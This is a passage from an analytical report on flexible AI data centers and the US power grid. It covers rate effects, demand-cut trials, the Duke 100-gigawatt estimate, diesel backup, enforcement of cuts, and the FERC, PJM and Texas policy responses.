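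| Uses the new costs and the new sales | 13.5 cents | nothing |
| Leaves the old rate in place | 14.0 cents | $60 million a year |
| Uses the new costs and the old sales | 16.2 cents | $324 million a year |

The data center is equally flexible in all three cases and lowers the cost of each kilowatt-hour by the same amount. If the commission combines the new costs with the old sales, households still face an increase of almost 16%. Real cases would usually be less extreme, because data centers pay less per kilowatt-hour than households do, and commissions often handle fuel costs separately. Some states also use decoupling, which returns extra revenue to customers when a utility sells more than the commission expected.

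Utilities can benefit from extra sales even without any mismatch in the figures. Dominion's chief executive, Bob Blue, said the company "benefited from better-than-budgeted sales" in the third quarter (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*). He also credited favorable weather, and his remark doesn't show how much of the extra revenue came from data centers. Between rate cases, a utility can generally keep such a gain unless the state has a rule for returning it. The wait between rate cases can also hurt the utility if its costs rise faster than its sales.

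Commissions have good reason to base rates on past sales, which they can verify. If they rely on a forecast that includes a new data center and the data center opens late, the utility may be unable to cover its costs and may ask for another increase. A commission could avoid most of this problem by setting rates on expected sales and correcting them once actual sales are known. Burgess argues that utilities should absorb more of the initial cost when their revenue is growing quickly.

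Some customers may soon see savings. Tom's Hardware's *Indiana power provider proposes $59 million rate cut for state* reports that the provider attributed its increased revenue to data centers and other large customers. The cut, which was still only a proposal, could save residential customers about $100 a year, more than the average saving in either Brattle's or Duke's estimates.

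## Can data centers cut their power use when the grid needs it?

The savings that Brattle and Duke modeled depend on data centers using less grid power when a utility asks. Small trials have shown that AI computing can cut its power use within about a minute and can keep it reduced for up to ten hours. There is much less evidence from full-size data centers, and none of these trials lasted as long as a winter cold spell can.

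### How a data center cuts its demand

An operator can either do less computing, or keep computing with power from its own batteries or generators.

The mildest way for a data center to cut its power use is to slow its chips. AI data centers run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), and software can lower the maximum power each one draws. In *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025), Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues found that mild limits slowed jobs only slightly but tighter ones slowed them much more. An operator can also give a job fewer chips, or save its progress and pause it.

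A data center can also use software to send users' requests to another site in a region with more power to spare, as long as that site has free chips.

Data centers can use batteries or generators to draw less power from the grid without reducing their computing. The backup batteries in most data centers last only minutes, so cutting grid use for an afternoon takes a much larger battery. Nvidia now has technical requirements for such batteries, and its suppliers include Tesla and Hitachi Energy, according to *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026).

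| Method | How quickly it works | How long it can last | Main cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing chips | Seconds | Hours | Jobs take longer |
| Pausing jobs | About a minute | Hours, with a growing backlog | Delayed work |
| Moving computing | Minutes | As long as the other site has free chips | Spare chips elsewhere |
| Large batteries | Less than a second | Usually two to four hours | Buying the battery |
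| Generators | Seconds to minutes | Until the fuel or permitted hours run out | Fuel, permits and pollution |

Running a diesel generator can cost much less than pausing paid work, so an operator that already owns generators would rather run them. Suppose a 100-megawatt data center has 25,000 chips, each earning $5 an hour. Each megawatt-hour then brings in $1,250 of computing revenue, while the energy itself costs about $75 in PJM this year. Pausing 25 megawatts of work for three hours would cost about $94,000 if customers took the work elsewhere, and much less if they were willing to wait. A diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, which costs $280 at $4 a gallon.

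A battery that could supply 25 megawatts for four hours would cost about $25 million, at an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour. This data center would earn that much in a little over eight days, so the battery would be worth buying if it got the site connected even a month earlier.

### Which work can wait

Training a model can usually wait, because the computers regularly save their progress. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, and batch jobs, such as summarizing a million documents overnight, can usually wait too. A chatbot's reply can't wait, though another data center might be able to produce it.

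*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) cites an EPRI estimate that training uses about 30% of a model's yearly energy and inference, or running the finished model, uses 60%. Some inference is batch work that can wait, but a data center that mainly answers live requests has far less to pause than one that trains models. Landlords who rent space to several technology companies have the added problem that they don't control their tenants' computing.

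Google began cutting data center power use at the grid's request with tasks that can be delayed, such as processing YouTube videos. Its post *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* says that data centers can be only so flexible because Search, Maps and cloud customers in essential industries such as healthcare need high reliability.

In Phoenix, Emerald AI and its partners sorted jobs into four tiers. The strictest allowed no slowdown, and the others let a job's average speed over three to six hours fall by up to 10%, 25% or 50%. The tiers are useful only if customers choose them, and customers will presumably want a discount for slower work.

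### The trials

The Phoenix test used 256 GPUs in a commercial Oracle data center. On two days in May 2025, when local electricity use was at its daily peak, the software cut the cluster's power to 25% below its average and held it there for three hours. It took 15 minutes to reduce the power and another 15 to restore it. The utilities required the cluster to stay below its earlier level afterwards, because a rush to catch up could create a new peak.

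The team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs, and no job slowed by more than its tier allowed. In one of the four job mixes, 14 of the 32 groups of chips ran work that allowed no slowdown. If every group drew the same power, the other 18 had to cut their power use by about 44% to reach the 25% target.

This is good evidence that the software works, but on a very small scale. At 400 watts each, the chips could draw about 102 kilowatts, so the cut was at most 26 kilowatts, or roughly the peak draw of eight or nine homes. The team had measured how each job would respond before the test. It calculated the cut from the power used by the chips, but cooling can account for 30% to 40% of a data center's energy. If the chips used 60% of a site's power and nothing else changed, cutting their use by 25% would lower the site's total by only 15%.

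Some of the people who helped set the test's terms have ties to Emerald AI. Jonathan Frankle of Databricks guided the choice of jobs and how much each could slow, according to Spieler's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*. David Rousseau is president of Salt River Project, one of the utilities that set the power targets. In a June 2026 presentation, Emerald AI listed Frankle as an investor and Rousseau as an adviser. A test run by people with no stake in the company would be more convincing, though these ties don't make the measurements wrong. The presentation also gives a 40% cut for the Phoenix trial, while Colangelo and colleagues report 25% for both utility events.

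The London trial was harder. Its 96 newer chips drew about 130 kilowatts and ran for five days, while National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests based on real events, some without warning. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster met all of the more than 200 power targets. It cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds, and by 40% in roughly a minute. Other cuts of 10% to 40% lasted two to ten hours.

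One London test imitated the moment when British football fans switch on their kettles at half-time. The cluster used 35% less power for half an hour, enough to offset about 15 kettles. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed throughout the trial, but the workload was a mix of training, fine-tuning and batch work, with no live requests from users.

A separate trial moved live requests from Ashburn, Virginia, to Chicago. Each site had 80 GPUs and a 60-kilowatt cluster. When the team limited the chips in Ashburn for three hours, a tenth of the requests moved to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts. Replies from Ashburn started about 30 milliseconds later, which few users would notice. A testing tool generated the requests, so the trial shows that the routing works but not how paying customers would react.

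Moving work to Chicago can relieve an overloaded line in Virginia, but it does little for a shortage across PJM, because Chicago is also in PJM's territory. *AI Inference-Aware Optimal Power Flow* (2026) proposes choosing where to send AI requests and which power plants to run in a single calculation that includes transmission line limits. That would avoid moving an overload from one place to another.

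By June 2026, Emerald AI had completed five trials:

| Trial | GPUs | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 256 | A planned cut lasting three hours |
| Chicago | 80 | Cuts when the software couldn't see what the jobs were |
| London | 96 | Long cuts and requests without warning |
| Virginia and Illinois | 160 | Moving requests between cities |
| Oregon | 144 | Direct instructions from a utility, with real work running |

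Sivaram counted six trials in September. The five in the table used 736 GPUs in total, while a large data center can have tens of thousands. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that larger sites will need to coordinate their computing, cooling and electrical equipment. A single training run, with its chips working in step, can also occupy most of a large data center, which would leave the operator fewer small jobs to choose from than in these trials.

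### Google's gigawatt and the Virginia site

Google has far more flexible demand under contract than Emerald AI has tested. In March, Terrell (2026) announced in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* that Google had reached 1 gigawatt of flexible demand across agreements with Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. Under these agreements, Google limits or delays some of its machine-learning work when a utility is short of power.

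Google has contracted to cut its power use by a gigawatt, but that does not mean it has ever cut that much. Some of the contracted capacity is for new data centers and may not exist yet. Google has reported reducing its machine-learning work during three grid events in Omaha in 2024, but it did not say by how many megawatts. It has a longer record of shifting ordinary computing in Belgium and Taiwan. Terrell also says the capability will be available only at certain locations.

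Google also pays other customers to use less power. In June, it agreed to fund a 100-megawatt virtual power plant in PJM's territory, run by Voltus. Google's head of data center energy considers this often faster and cheaper than making the company's own data centers flexible (Lutz 2026, *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM*). By October, the project had grown to more than a gigawatt (Howland 2026, *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*).

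This is separate from the gigawatt in Google's utility contracts. Paying homes and factories to cut their use can help PJM as much during a regional shortage, but it won't relieve a line that serves Google's data center unless those customers are on the same part of the grid.

The first large test of Emerald AI's software is supposed to take place in Manassas, Virginia. Nvidia, Emerald AI, Digital Realty, PJM and EPRI announced the 96-megawatt site in October 2025 and planned to open it in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global (2025). In June, Emerald AI expected it to open in the second half of the year, with about 25,000 GPUs. Sivaram wrote in September that it would start "later this year". There seems to be no public report that it had opened by early December.

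Data centers often open late, so the delay is weak evidence about the software. But it means the alliance is asking regulators to rely on the technology before its main demonstration has produced any results.

The best evidence that computing can make deep cuts in power use at full scale comes from cryptocurrency mining. Norris and colleagues report that a bitcoin miner in Texas has at times reduced its demand by 95%, and that in one month it earned more from doing so than from mining. Mining is unusually easy to interrupt because no customer is waiting for the result.

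### Where the 100 gigawatts comes from

Sivaram's claim that the existing grid has room for 100 gigawatts of flexible data centers comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, which lead author Tyler Norris and colleagues published at Duke University in 2025. Norris is now head of advanced energy market innovation at Google, one of the alliance's founders, according to Harder.

The study covers 22 regions with about 95% of the country's peak demand. Norris and colleagues took hourly electricity use from 2016 to 2024 and found each region's highest demand in summer and in winter. They then added a constant amount of new demand to every hour and calculated how much of it would have to go whenever the total exceeded the old record:

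required cut = existing demand + new demand − record demand for that season

Suppose a region with a record summer demand of 10,000 megawatts adds 1,000 megawatts of data centers. When existing customers use 9,300 megawatts, the data centers must cut 300, or 30%, to keep total demand from exceeding the old record. The data centers must cut 900 megawatts when existing customers use 9,900, and stop drawing grid power completely when existing customers match the record.

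Norris and colleagues found that the grid has room for 98 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers give up 0.5% of the electricity they could use in a year. These customers would have to make some cut in an average of 177 hours a year, for about two hours at a time. Giving up 0.25% makes room for 76 gigawatts, and giving up 1% makes room for 126.

Spieler, who is Nvidia's head of energy, says data centers could unlock the 100 gigawatts by cutting "just 25%" for two hours at a time. That is close to the average cut: 0.5% of a year is about 44 hours at full power, and spreading those over 177 hours gives 25%. But the size of the cut varies widely from hour to hour:

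| Size of the required cut | Average hours a year |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 52 |
| 10% to 25% | 54 |
| 25% to 50% | 49 |
| More than 50% | 22 |

A data center that could cut its power use by only 25% would fall short in 71 of the 177 hours, including the hours of highest demand. The software trials reached 40%, so a data center would need batteries or generators for the deepest cuts. Adding fewer gigawatts of new demand would make those cuts less frequent.

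The study leaves out limits on transmission lines and on how quickly power plants can change their output. A data center could overload the line that serves it without raising the region's peak. Norris and colleagues say their results aren't an accurate estimate of how much demand the grid can add. They add that the true figure could be higher, partly because utilities hold reserves above their past peaks and real data centers don't run at full power all the time.

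The 98 gigawatts is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how much generating capacity is idle outside the peak, but a poor guide to how many data centers could connect at particular sites. The estimate is also becoming dated, because data centers that have opened in PJM's territory since 2024 have presumably used some of the 18 gigawatts of room that Norris and colleagues found there.

### Would flexible data centers prevent blackouts?

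PJM tries to buy enough capacity that a shortage would force it to cut off customers on no more than one day in ten years, on average. Its latest auction left it with reserves of 14.7% above forecast peak demand, about 6,800 megawatts below its target. PJM therefore expects to run short more often than its standard allows, though blackouts aren't certain because the reserves are still considerable.

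Cutting data centers' demand would reduce that risk. If Google's entire contracted gigawatt were in PJM's territory, it would close about 15% of the gap, but only one of the five utilities, Indiana Michigan Power, is there. Google's virtual power plant could also close about 15% of the gap, unless PJM's auction already counts some of the same customers.

PJM's modeling now puts most of the risk of shortages in winter, although the alliance usually describes shortages on hot afternoons. Gas plants and pipelines can freeze when demand for heat is high, and solar panels produce little during the early morning and evening peaks. At the worst point of Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, almost a quarter of PJM's generating capacity was unavailable.

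A cold spell can last for days, which is much harder for a data center to handle than a hot afternoon. Suppose the 100-megawatt data center has to cut 25 megawatts for 72 hours. That comes to 1,800 megawatt-hours, while its four-hour battery holds 100. The battery could recharge overnight if the grid had power to spare, but in severe cold the grid might not. Then the operator would have to run generators or let unfinished work pile up for three days.

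Even then, the cut would cost at most $2.25 million of computing, or about 0.2% of what this data center earns in a year. Many operators would probably accept that in exchange for an earlier connection. Regulators lack evidence that a data center would keep such a cut going while its customers complained. They could get some by requiring a two- or three-day test in winter.

The Duke estimate is of little use for judging this risk because it compares demand with past demand. Its method might require no cut on a cold night when many plants have broken down but demand is well below the record. Norris and colleagues acknowledge that peak demand is an imperfect stand-in for the hours when a shortage is most likely, and expect the mismatch to grow as wind and solar expand.

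### Losing too much demand at once

A data center can also endanger the grid by cutting its power use too suddenly. When a fault on a nearby line makes the voltage dip, the data center's protective equipment can switch the computers to backup power within a fraction of a second. If many data centers do this at once, the grid's frequency and voltage rise, and if they rise too far, power plants disconnect to avoid damage.

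In July 2024, Northern Virginia lost about 1,500 megawatts of data center demand this way. The July 2026 loss there, described earlier, was about twice as large. After such a loss, operators have to bring the demand back gradually, because returning it all at once could cause another disturbance.

A fast response to a utility's request could cause a similar problem if operators don't coordinate. If data centers drawing 20,000 megawatts cut their use by 30% within 40 seconds, as the London cluster did, demand would fall by 6,000 megawatts. That would help after a large power plant failed, but it would be dangerous if a faulty signal triggered it. Norris and colleagues warn that rapid cuts by large customers could destabilize weaker parts of the grid. Changing power use over 15 minutes, as in Phoenix, is much safer for an ordinary peak.

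Staying connected through a voltage dip depends on a data center's power equipment, not on the software that schedules its computing. ESIG, an association of power system engineers, covers sudden disturbances and planning for flexibility in separate companion reports to *Grid Integration of Large Loads* (2026). Regulators should likewise test a data center's ability to stay connected separately from its ability to make planned cuts in power use, because it could pass every test of planned cuts and still disconnect during a voltage dip.

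### Diesel generators in a heat wave

A hard case is an operator that keeps its promise by burning diesel. Suppose a utility asks the operator of the 100-megawatt data center to cut its grid power by 25 megawatts for six hours on a very hot day. The operator starts ten large generators, and the site then draws only 75 megawatts from the grid while every chip keeps running.

Wittenberg and Storrow reported in *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid* (July 2026) that extreme temperatures were threatening to strain the grid as demand from data centers grew.

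Running diesel generators relieves the grid as much as using a battery or pausing computing would. By the earlier estimates, the operator spends about $42,000 on fuel to protect $187,500 of computing, while neighbors breathe the exhaust from roughly 10,500 gallons of diesel. Generators that only just meet the US "Tier 2" emission standard, which is common for backup units, could emit almost a metric ton of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel combined in those six hours.

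If reliability is the only test, a data center that switches to diesel has kept its promise. Under the technology neutrality that Parker wants, running on diesel would count the same as pausing computing. Because diesel is so much cheaper for the operator than interrupting work, a rule based only on power drawn from the grid would encourage its use. A regulator could prevent this by adding an emissions limit and still let the operator choose the technology.

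Air permits can also prevent a data center from keeping a promise to run on diesel generators. They usually limit how long backup generators may run outside an emergency, and 177 hours a year could exceed that limit. In 2023, Virginia's environmental regulators dropped a plan to let data centers rely on diesel generators, according to a news article that Norris and colleagues cite. A utility needs to know which equipment an operator intends to use, whether the permits allow enough hours, and whether fuel trucks could reach the site during a long winter storm.

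### Measuring a cut and enforcing it

A utility can easily measure how much power a data center uses, but has to estimate how much it would have used without the request. That estimate is the baseline, often an average of the same hours on recent similar days:

cut = baseline − measured use

Suppose a data center used an average of 80 megawatts at 5 p.m. on the last five weekdays, and uses 60 at that hour during a shortage. With the average as its baseline, the utility records a cut of 20 megawatts. But if a large training run finished that morning, the data center might have used only 65 anyway, and the true cut would be 5. An operator that expects a request to cut power could also run extra work beforehand to raise its baseline.

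A fixed limit avoids this. The contract could say that the data center must use no more than 60 megawatts when asked, whatever it was using before. The utility only has to read the meter, and its engineers can plan a connection knowing the most the site will draw during a request. But a data center already using 55 megawatts can comply without doing anything. That is fine if the goal is to protect a line that can carry 60, but the utility shouldn't pay for it as if it were a new cut.

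The meter should cover the whole site, including cooling, and the contract should define more than the size of the cut. EPRI's *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), written with National Grid, Emerald AI and the data center company Nebius, lists response time, rate of change, duration and number of events per year. According to the paper, grid planners can treat flexibility as infrastructure only if it is "repeatable, enforceable, and verifiable". Surprise tests like those in London would help with repeatability and verification.

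Enforcement depends on the penalty. An operator has a financial reason to comply only if:

penalty per megawatt-hour > value of the computing it would give up per megawatt-hour

In the running example, the penalty would have to exceed $1,250. At $500, the operator would earn more by ignoring the request and paying the fine than by complying. Charging the ordinary price of electricity would have almost no effect. The penalty would also have to rise if chips earned more from each unit of power.

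Taking away part of the connection would be a much stronger threat. If the utility permanently lowered this data center's limit by a quarter after repeated failures, the operator would lose about $270 million of computing a year. Utilities might be reluctant to do that to one of their largest customers, so the contract should state how many failures trigger the reduction.

A penalty applies only after a data center has failed to cut its power, and an operator in the middle of a valuable job may decide to pay even a large one. For the worst emergencies, the utility needs a switch that it controls. Suddenly disconnecting a whole site could damage the site's work and disturb the grid, so the utility would first send a signal to reduce power in steps and use the switch only if the data center didn't respond.

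## Faster connection in return for flexibility: how regulators and utilities answered

By December 2026, federal regulators had accepted the alliance's basic bargain, in which a data center connects sooner if it agrees to use less grid power in certain hours. FERC has approved one version for the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, and is reviewing proposals from other regions, but it rejected most of a plan from PJM. Several utilities also like the idea, though at least one insists on a switch that can disconnect the data center. Investor-owned utilities, however, can earn more by building new lines than by avoiding them.

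### What each side gives up

Most customers have firm service, meaning their utility promises them grid power at every hour. A flexible data center accepts non-firm service for some or all of its demand, so the grid operator can cut that part when the system is strained. In exchange, the data center can connect before the utility finishes the upgrades that firm service would require.

SPP, for example, offers large customers non-firm service for up to seven years while utilities build the upgrades, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). Howland's *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service* (2026) reports that SPP can cut their service during that time when grid conditions are tight. SPP also has a study process that aims to give large customers a decision within 90 days.

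Temporary and permanent limits affect other customers' bills very differently. In the earlier example, an upgrade costing $20 million a year left other customers paying $9 million a year more than before the data center came. If the developer accepts a limit only until the upgrade is ready, the utility still builds the upgrade, and the $9 million annual increase is only delayed by a few years. If the limit is permanent, the utility never needs the upgrade. Sivaram's argument about avoided upgrades therefore depends on permanent limits, but many developers would presumably prefer temporary ones that end in full service.

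A temporary limit could still save money if the utility used the time to measure how much power the data center draws. If demand levels off at 60 megawatts instead of 100, a smaller upgrade may be enough. But lines and large transformers take years to order and build, so the utility would often have to commit to an upgrade before it knew how much capacity the data center needed.

A data center that volunteers for a limit expects something in return, usually a faster connection, but a regulator can impose a limit on every large customer without offering anything.

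| Arrangement | How long the limit lasts | Who chooses it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPP's conditional service | Up to seven years | The data center | Approved |
| Interim non-firm service in PJM | Until the upgrades are ready | The data center | FERC has set terms for data centers that share a site with a power plant, and is considering it for others |
| Contract demand service in PJM | Permanently | The data center | Same as above |
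| PJM's curtailment plan | As long as the data center lacks matching new generation | PJM, unless the data center brings new supply | FERC rejected most of it |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Permanently, for emergencies | The state | Law since 2025 |

### Where "three to five years" comes from

The best evidence on how much time flexibility saves is a December 2025 study by the software companies Camus and encoord and Princeton University's ZERO Lab. Brancucci and colleagues found that a 500-megawatt data center could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than usual. Google paid for the research and reviewed it before publication, and Sivaram was among the outside reviewers. Camus and encoord, which have since joined AEMA, sell software that utilities could use for such studies. Brancucci and colleagues say the conclusions are their own.

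They modeled six real candidate sites in one PJM utility's territory. Encoord simulated the transmission lines for every hour of a year, Princeton modeled the region's power plants, and Camus worked out which mix of batteries, generators and other resources each site would need. Four of the six sites had too little transmission capacity. All six faced a shortage of generation, because they assumed PJM has none to spare.

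Grid power was available at the constrained sites for more than 99% of hours, and the data centers relied on their own resources for the other 40 to 70 hours a year. Overloaded lines accounted for 7 to 35 of those hours, in events lasting 4 to 16 hours, and generation shortages accounted for about 32, mostly in extreme weather. The yearly total is small, but a 16-hour event would outlast a four-hour battery and every software trial described earlier.

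The saving of three to five years is mostly an assumption. The study assumes that building a data center and its ordinary connection takes two years and that a major transmission upgrade takes five to seven, a difference of three to five years. The modeling shows that the data center could operate in the meantime, but it doesn't test how long upgrades take. Brancucci and colleagues note that actual timelines range from two to ten years, so the saving at a particular site could be from zero to eight years.

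The result also depends on the data center bringing its own capacity. Otherwise, even a data center that got around an overloaded line could wait about five years for new generation to cover its firm demand. AEMA's principles don't require data centers to bring capacity, so the study supports a more demanding arrangement than the alliance proposes.

The cost figures make this clearer. Each gigawatt of data centers adds $764 million to the cost of supplying the region, and three things offset nearly all of it:

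| What offsets the cost | Amount per gigawatt | Share of the added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Making 20% of the data center's demand non-firm | $78 million | 10% |
| Capacity that the data center pays for | $326 million | 43% |
| The data center's payments for energy | $329 million | 43% |

The data center's payments cover more than eight times as much of the added cost as its flexibility avoids. By these figures, a flexible connection without the new capacity would leave about $357 million per gigawatt, nearly half of the added cost, uncovered before counting any ordinary capacity charges the data center paid. The developer might still have to wait for new power plants.

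### FERC's orders to the grid operators

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six grid operators to defend or change their rules for large customers. It listed five areas for reform, including new transmission services for flexible customers and protection against cost shifts.

FERC's order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), covers new commercial or industrial customers that draw at least 50 megawatts at one site, connect at more than 69 kilovolts and don't share the site with a power plant. In FERC's preliminary view, PJM's rules appear unreasonable because they offer no suitable service to large customers that are "willing and able" to limit their use of the grid.

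It asked PJM to consider an interim non-firm service, for use while utilities build upgrades, and a permanent service called contract demand. Contract demand entitles a data center to a fixed number of megawatts, on either a firm or a non-firm basis. FERC already requires data centers that share a site with a power plant to have equipment that keeps their draw within the approved level if they use either service.

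Suppose the 100-megawatt data center takes 60 megawatts of firm contract demand, never draws more than that, and pays for transmission in proportion. The utility needs no upgrade, the data center pays $6.1 million of the $200 million annual cost, and other customers pay $193.9 million. If the data center instead had firm service for all 100 megawatts, with the $20 million upgrade, other customers would pay $209 million. The permanent limit saves them about $15 million a year, and they pay less than they did before the data center came.

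To deal with data centers that never open or use less power than they requested, FERC also proposes an agreement that guarantees a minimum contribution to transmission costs, based on the megawatts requested and backed by financial security. In the earlier example of a $10-million-a-year upgrade, other customers paid $203.6 million when the data center drew only 60 megawatts, and $210 million when its developer canceled. If the guarantee equaled what the data center would have paid at 100 megawatts, other customers would pay $199.5 million in both cases. The proposal goes further than AEMA's published principles, which don't cover equipment that a utility builds for a customer that never arrives.

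In its orders, FERC didn't question PJM's existing method of dividing the cost of upgrades across its region, and it left it to the states to prevent cost shifts among retail customers. Ratepayer advocates from five states objected that the PJM order doesn't address who pays for network upgrades, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*.

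Large technology companies have their own complaints about payment terms. Utility Dive reported that Microsoft, which was not one of AEMA's launch partners, challenged a Wisconsin transmission company's proposed agreements for large customers and asked FERC to arrange settlement talks. Wisconsin's utility commission thought the agreements improved on past practice but were "far from fully responsive" to FERC's order.

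An optional 90-day extension moved the grid operators' deadline to reply to mid-November. Five of the six had submitted reforms by 19 November, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). The sixth was probably New York's operator, which had told FERC in July that it was aiming for about March 2027, according to a memo by the law firm Day Pitney.

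PJM proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other operators focused on flexibility, rules for data centers that bring their own capacity, and making costs more transparent. PJM's proposal could speed up connections even for data centers that offer no flexibility, which would weaken the case for offering faster connection as a reward for flexibility.

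Outside parties have until about 15 December to comment on the November filings, according to the energy research group RMI, so decisions are unlikely before 2027. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said in June that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026).

### PJM's auction and curtailment plans

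PJM needs more than a rule about crowded lines because it is also short of generation. In July, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* that PJM wanted to address the shortage by buying more supply and cutting data centers' demand.

PJM's curtailment plan would have let new data centers connect without bringing new supply if they agreed to lose power first when the grid was short, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). This is close to AEMA's bargain, although a data center's only other choice would have been to bring its own supply. In October, FERC kept two small parts of the plan and rejected the rest, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

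The objection about state authority leaves a practical problem, because a regional shortage of power plants affects 13 states. If one state requires its data centers to cut their power use, it will share the benefit with 12 others that may not require the same. A PJM-wide rule would avoid this, but FERC has now ruled out PJM's first attempt at one.

The finding about discrimination may also matter to the alliance. If FERC is wary of a rule that treats some new customers worse than others, it may be equally wary of one that moves flexible data centers ahead of a factory that applied earlier. The services in FERC's June orders mostly avoid this problem because any large customer that can limit its electricity use could choose them.

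Before PJM filed its plan, the market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM could make large customers wait until there was enough capacity to serve them. RTO Insider reported that FERC denied the complaint and said it was considering the issues in other cases. Waiting would have protected existing customers more directly than curtailment, but it would not have given data centers a faster connection.

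PJM's other plan is a one-time "backstop" auction to buy extra capacity. PJM said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). It had intended to accept offers from 30 September, but delayed the auction after FERC, concerned about who would pay, approved only part of the plan. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, reacted by criticizing PJM (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

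The lower forecasts mentioned earlier could shrink the auction by about 6,200 megawatts, roughly six times the flexible demand Google has under contract nationwide. Better forecasts may therefore help PJM's customers more in the short run than flexible data centers can, and improving the forecasts requires no new technology.

### Texas makes part of it compulsory

Texas, where most of the grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction, has taken a different approach. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies to new customers of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power during a grid emergency, when it would otherwise have to black out other customers. The law also requires the grid operator, ERCOT, to create a program that pays large customers to use less power before an emergency begins.

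Texas also has a voluntary option. A large customer can register as a "controllable load resource", which lets ERCOT's dispatch system raise or lower the customer's power use every few minutes, much as it does with a power plant. The data center has to be far more responsive than an emergency switch requires, and it can help the grid on ordinary days.

The compulsory switch doesn't get anyone a faster connection, since every new large customer must have it. A state can therefore obtain some of the reliability AEMA offers without offering faster connections in return. But the switch does less to hold down bills, because planners can't skip an upgrade because of a device meant for rare emergencies.

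### What utilities want in return

The utilities' statements below all predate the alliance, so they concern flexible data centers in general. FERC cites November 2025 comments from National Grid, later a launch partner of the alliance, among those arguing that flexible customers can delay or reduce the need for grid upgrades. Microsoft, the Land Trust Alliance (a conservation group) and an association of industrial electricity users took the same view. So did a group that FERC abbreviates as AEMA, which must be the older Advanced Energy Management Alliance, since the relaunch was still ten months away.

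AES, another launch partner, owns an Ohio utility that expects more than 6,300 megawatts of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. The utility, AES Ohio, has promised to count Amazon's payments under a construction agreement toward its transmission costs, so that other customers don't pay those costs. That promise would protect customers whether or not Amazon's data center was flexible.

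Silicon Valley Power, the city-owned utility of Santa Clara, California, is more demanding. It serves 58 data centers in 20 square miles and is preparing a trial in which Emerald AI's software will reduce the power use of an Nvidia data center during simulated emergencies. Chris Karwick, the utility's chief operating officer, told Construction Dive it was "non-negotiable" that a data center wanting a faster connection and more capacity must also give the utility complete control of a breaker that can disconnect it.

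That condition is hard to reconcile with how Emerald AI describes its service. Mansi Shah, its head of product, said that utilities keep full authority to call for a cut, but that data centers set "hard floors" to protect critical work under all circumstances. Opening a breaker would cut power to that work too. Even if the utility used the breaker only as a last resort, the contract would have to make clear that the data center's floor no longer applies once the breaker is opened.

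Anuja Ratnayake, who leads EPRI's work on flexible data centers, sees reasons for caution on both sides. Operators fear that a sudden disconnection to protect grid equipment would damage data center hardware that may be worth more. Utilities have learned from earlier demand response programs that they can't always rely on voluntary cuts.

Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility that took part in one of Emerald AI's trials, already asks about flexibility when it studies a new data center. Isaac Barrow, its senior manager of data centers, said ordinary bill credits are too small to make AI companies interrupt profitable work. He thinks a faster connection could be a strong enough incentive if the utility can see the data center's power use and control it. His view supports the alliance's choice of reward, but his conditions are stricter than those in its principles.

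Some developers seem ready to accept such terms. James Kacergis of TeraWulf, which is building a 750-megawatt AI data center, said a company that wants large amounts of grid power "cannot have 100% of the hours". He added that it isn't yet clear how large or long a reduction in power data center customers will tolerate.

Other utilities worry more about paying for the lines. City-owned and cooperative utilities often buy transmission service from larger neighbors, and the American Public Power Association warned FERC that these buyers could end up "shouldering massive costs" if data centers use less power than forecast. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, argued that a state's large-load tariff protects the retail customers of the utility serving the data center but not other utilities that share the same lines. Kansas regulators similarly said that their own tariff can't recover the cost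 of regional lines planned for data centers that never open.

Utilities have nevertheless signed flexible contracts, including the five with Google described earlier. None of those five utilities was among AEMA's launch partners, so membership in the alliance is a poor indicator of which utilities are willing to sign them.

### Why a utility may prefer to build

An investor-owned utility earns a return on what it builds and usually gets nothing extra for avoiding construction. Suppose it spends $500 million on a new line, raises half the money from shareholders, and is allowed to earn 10% on that half, for a profit of $25 million in the first year. If a data center's flexibility makes the line unnecessary, customers save money but the utility forgoes that profit.

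The Brattle study of an imaginary utility, described earlier, shows the same conflict on a larger scale. The utility earns $435 million a year if it meets new demand by building as usual, but only $390 million if it makes better use of its existing system. The second option lowers customers' rates by 4.8% but costs shareholders $45 million a year, about a tenth of their earnings.

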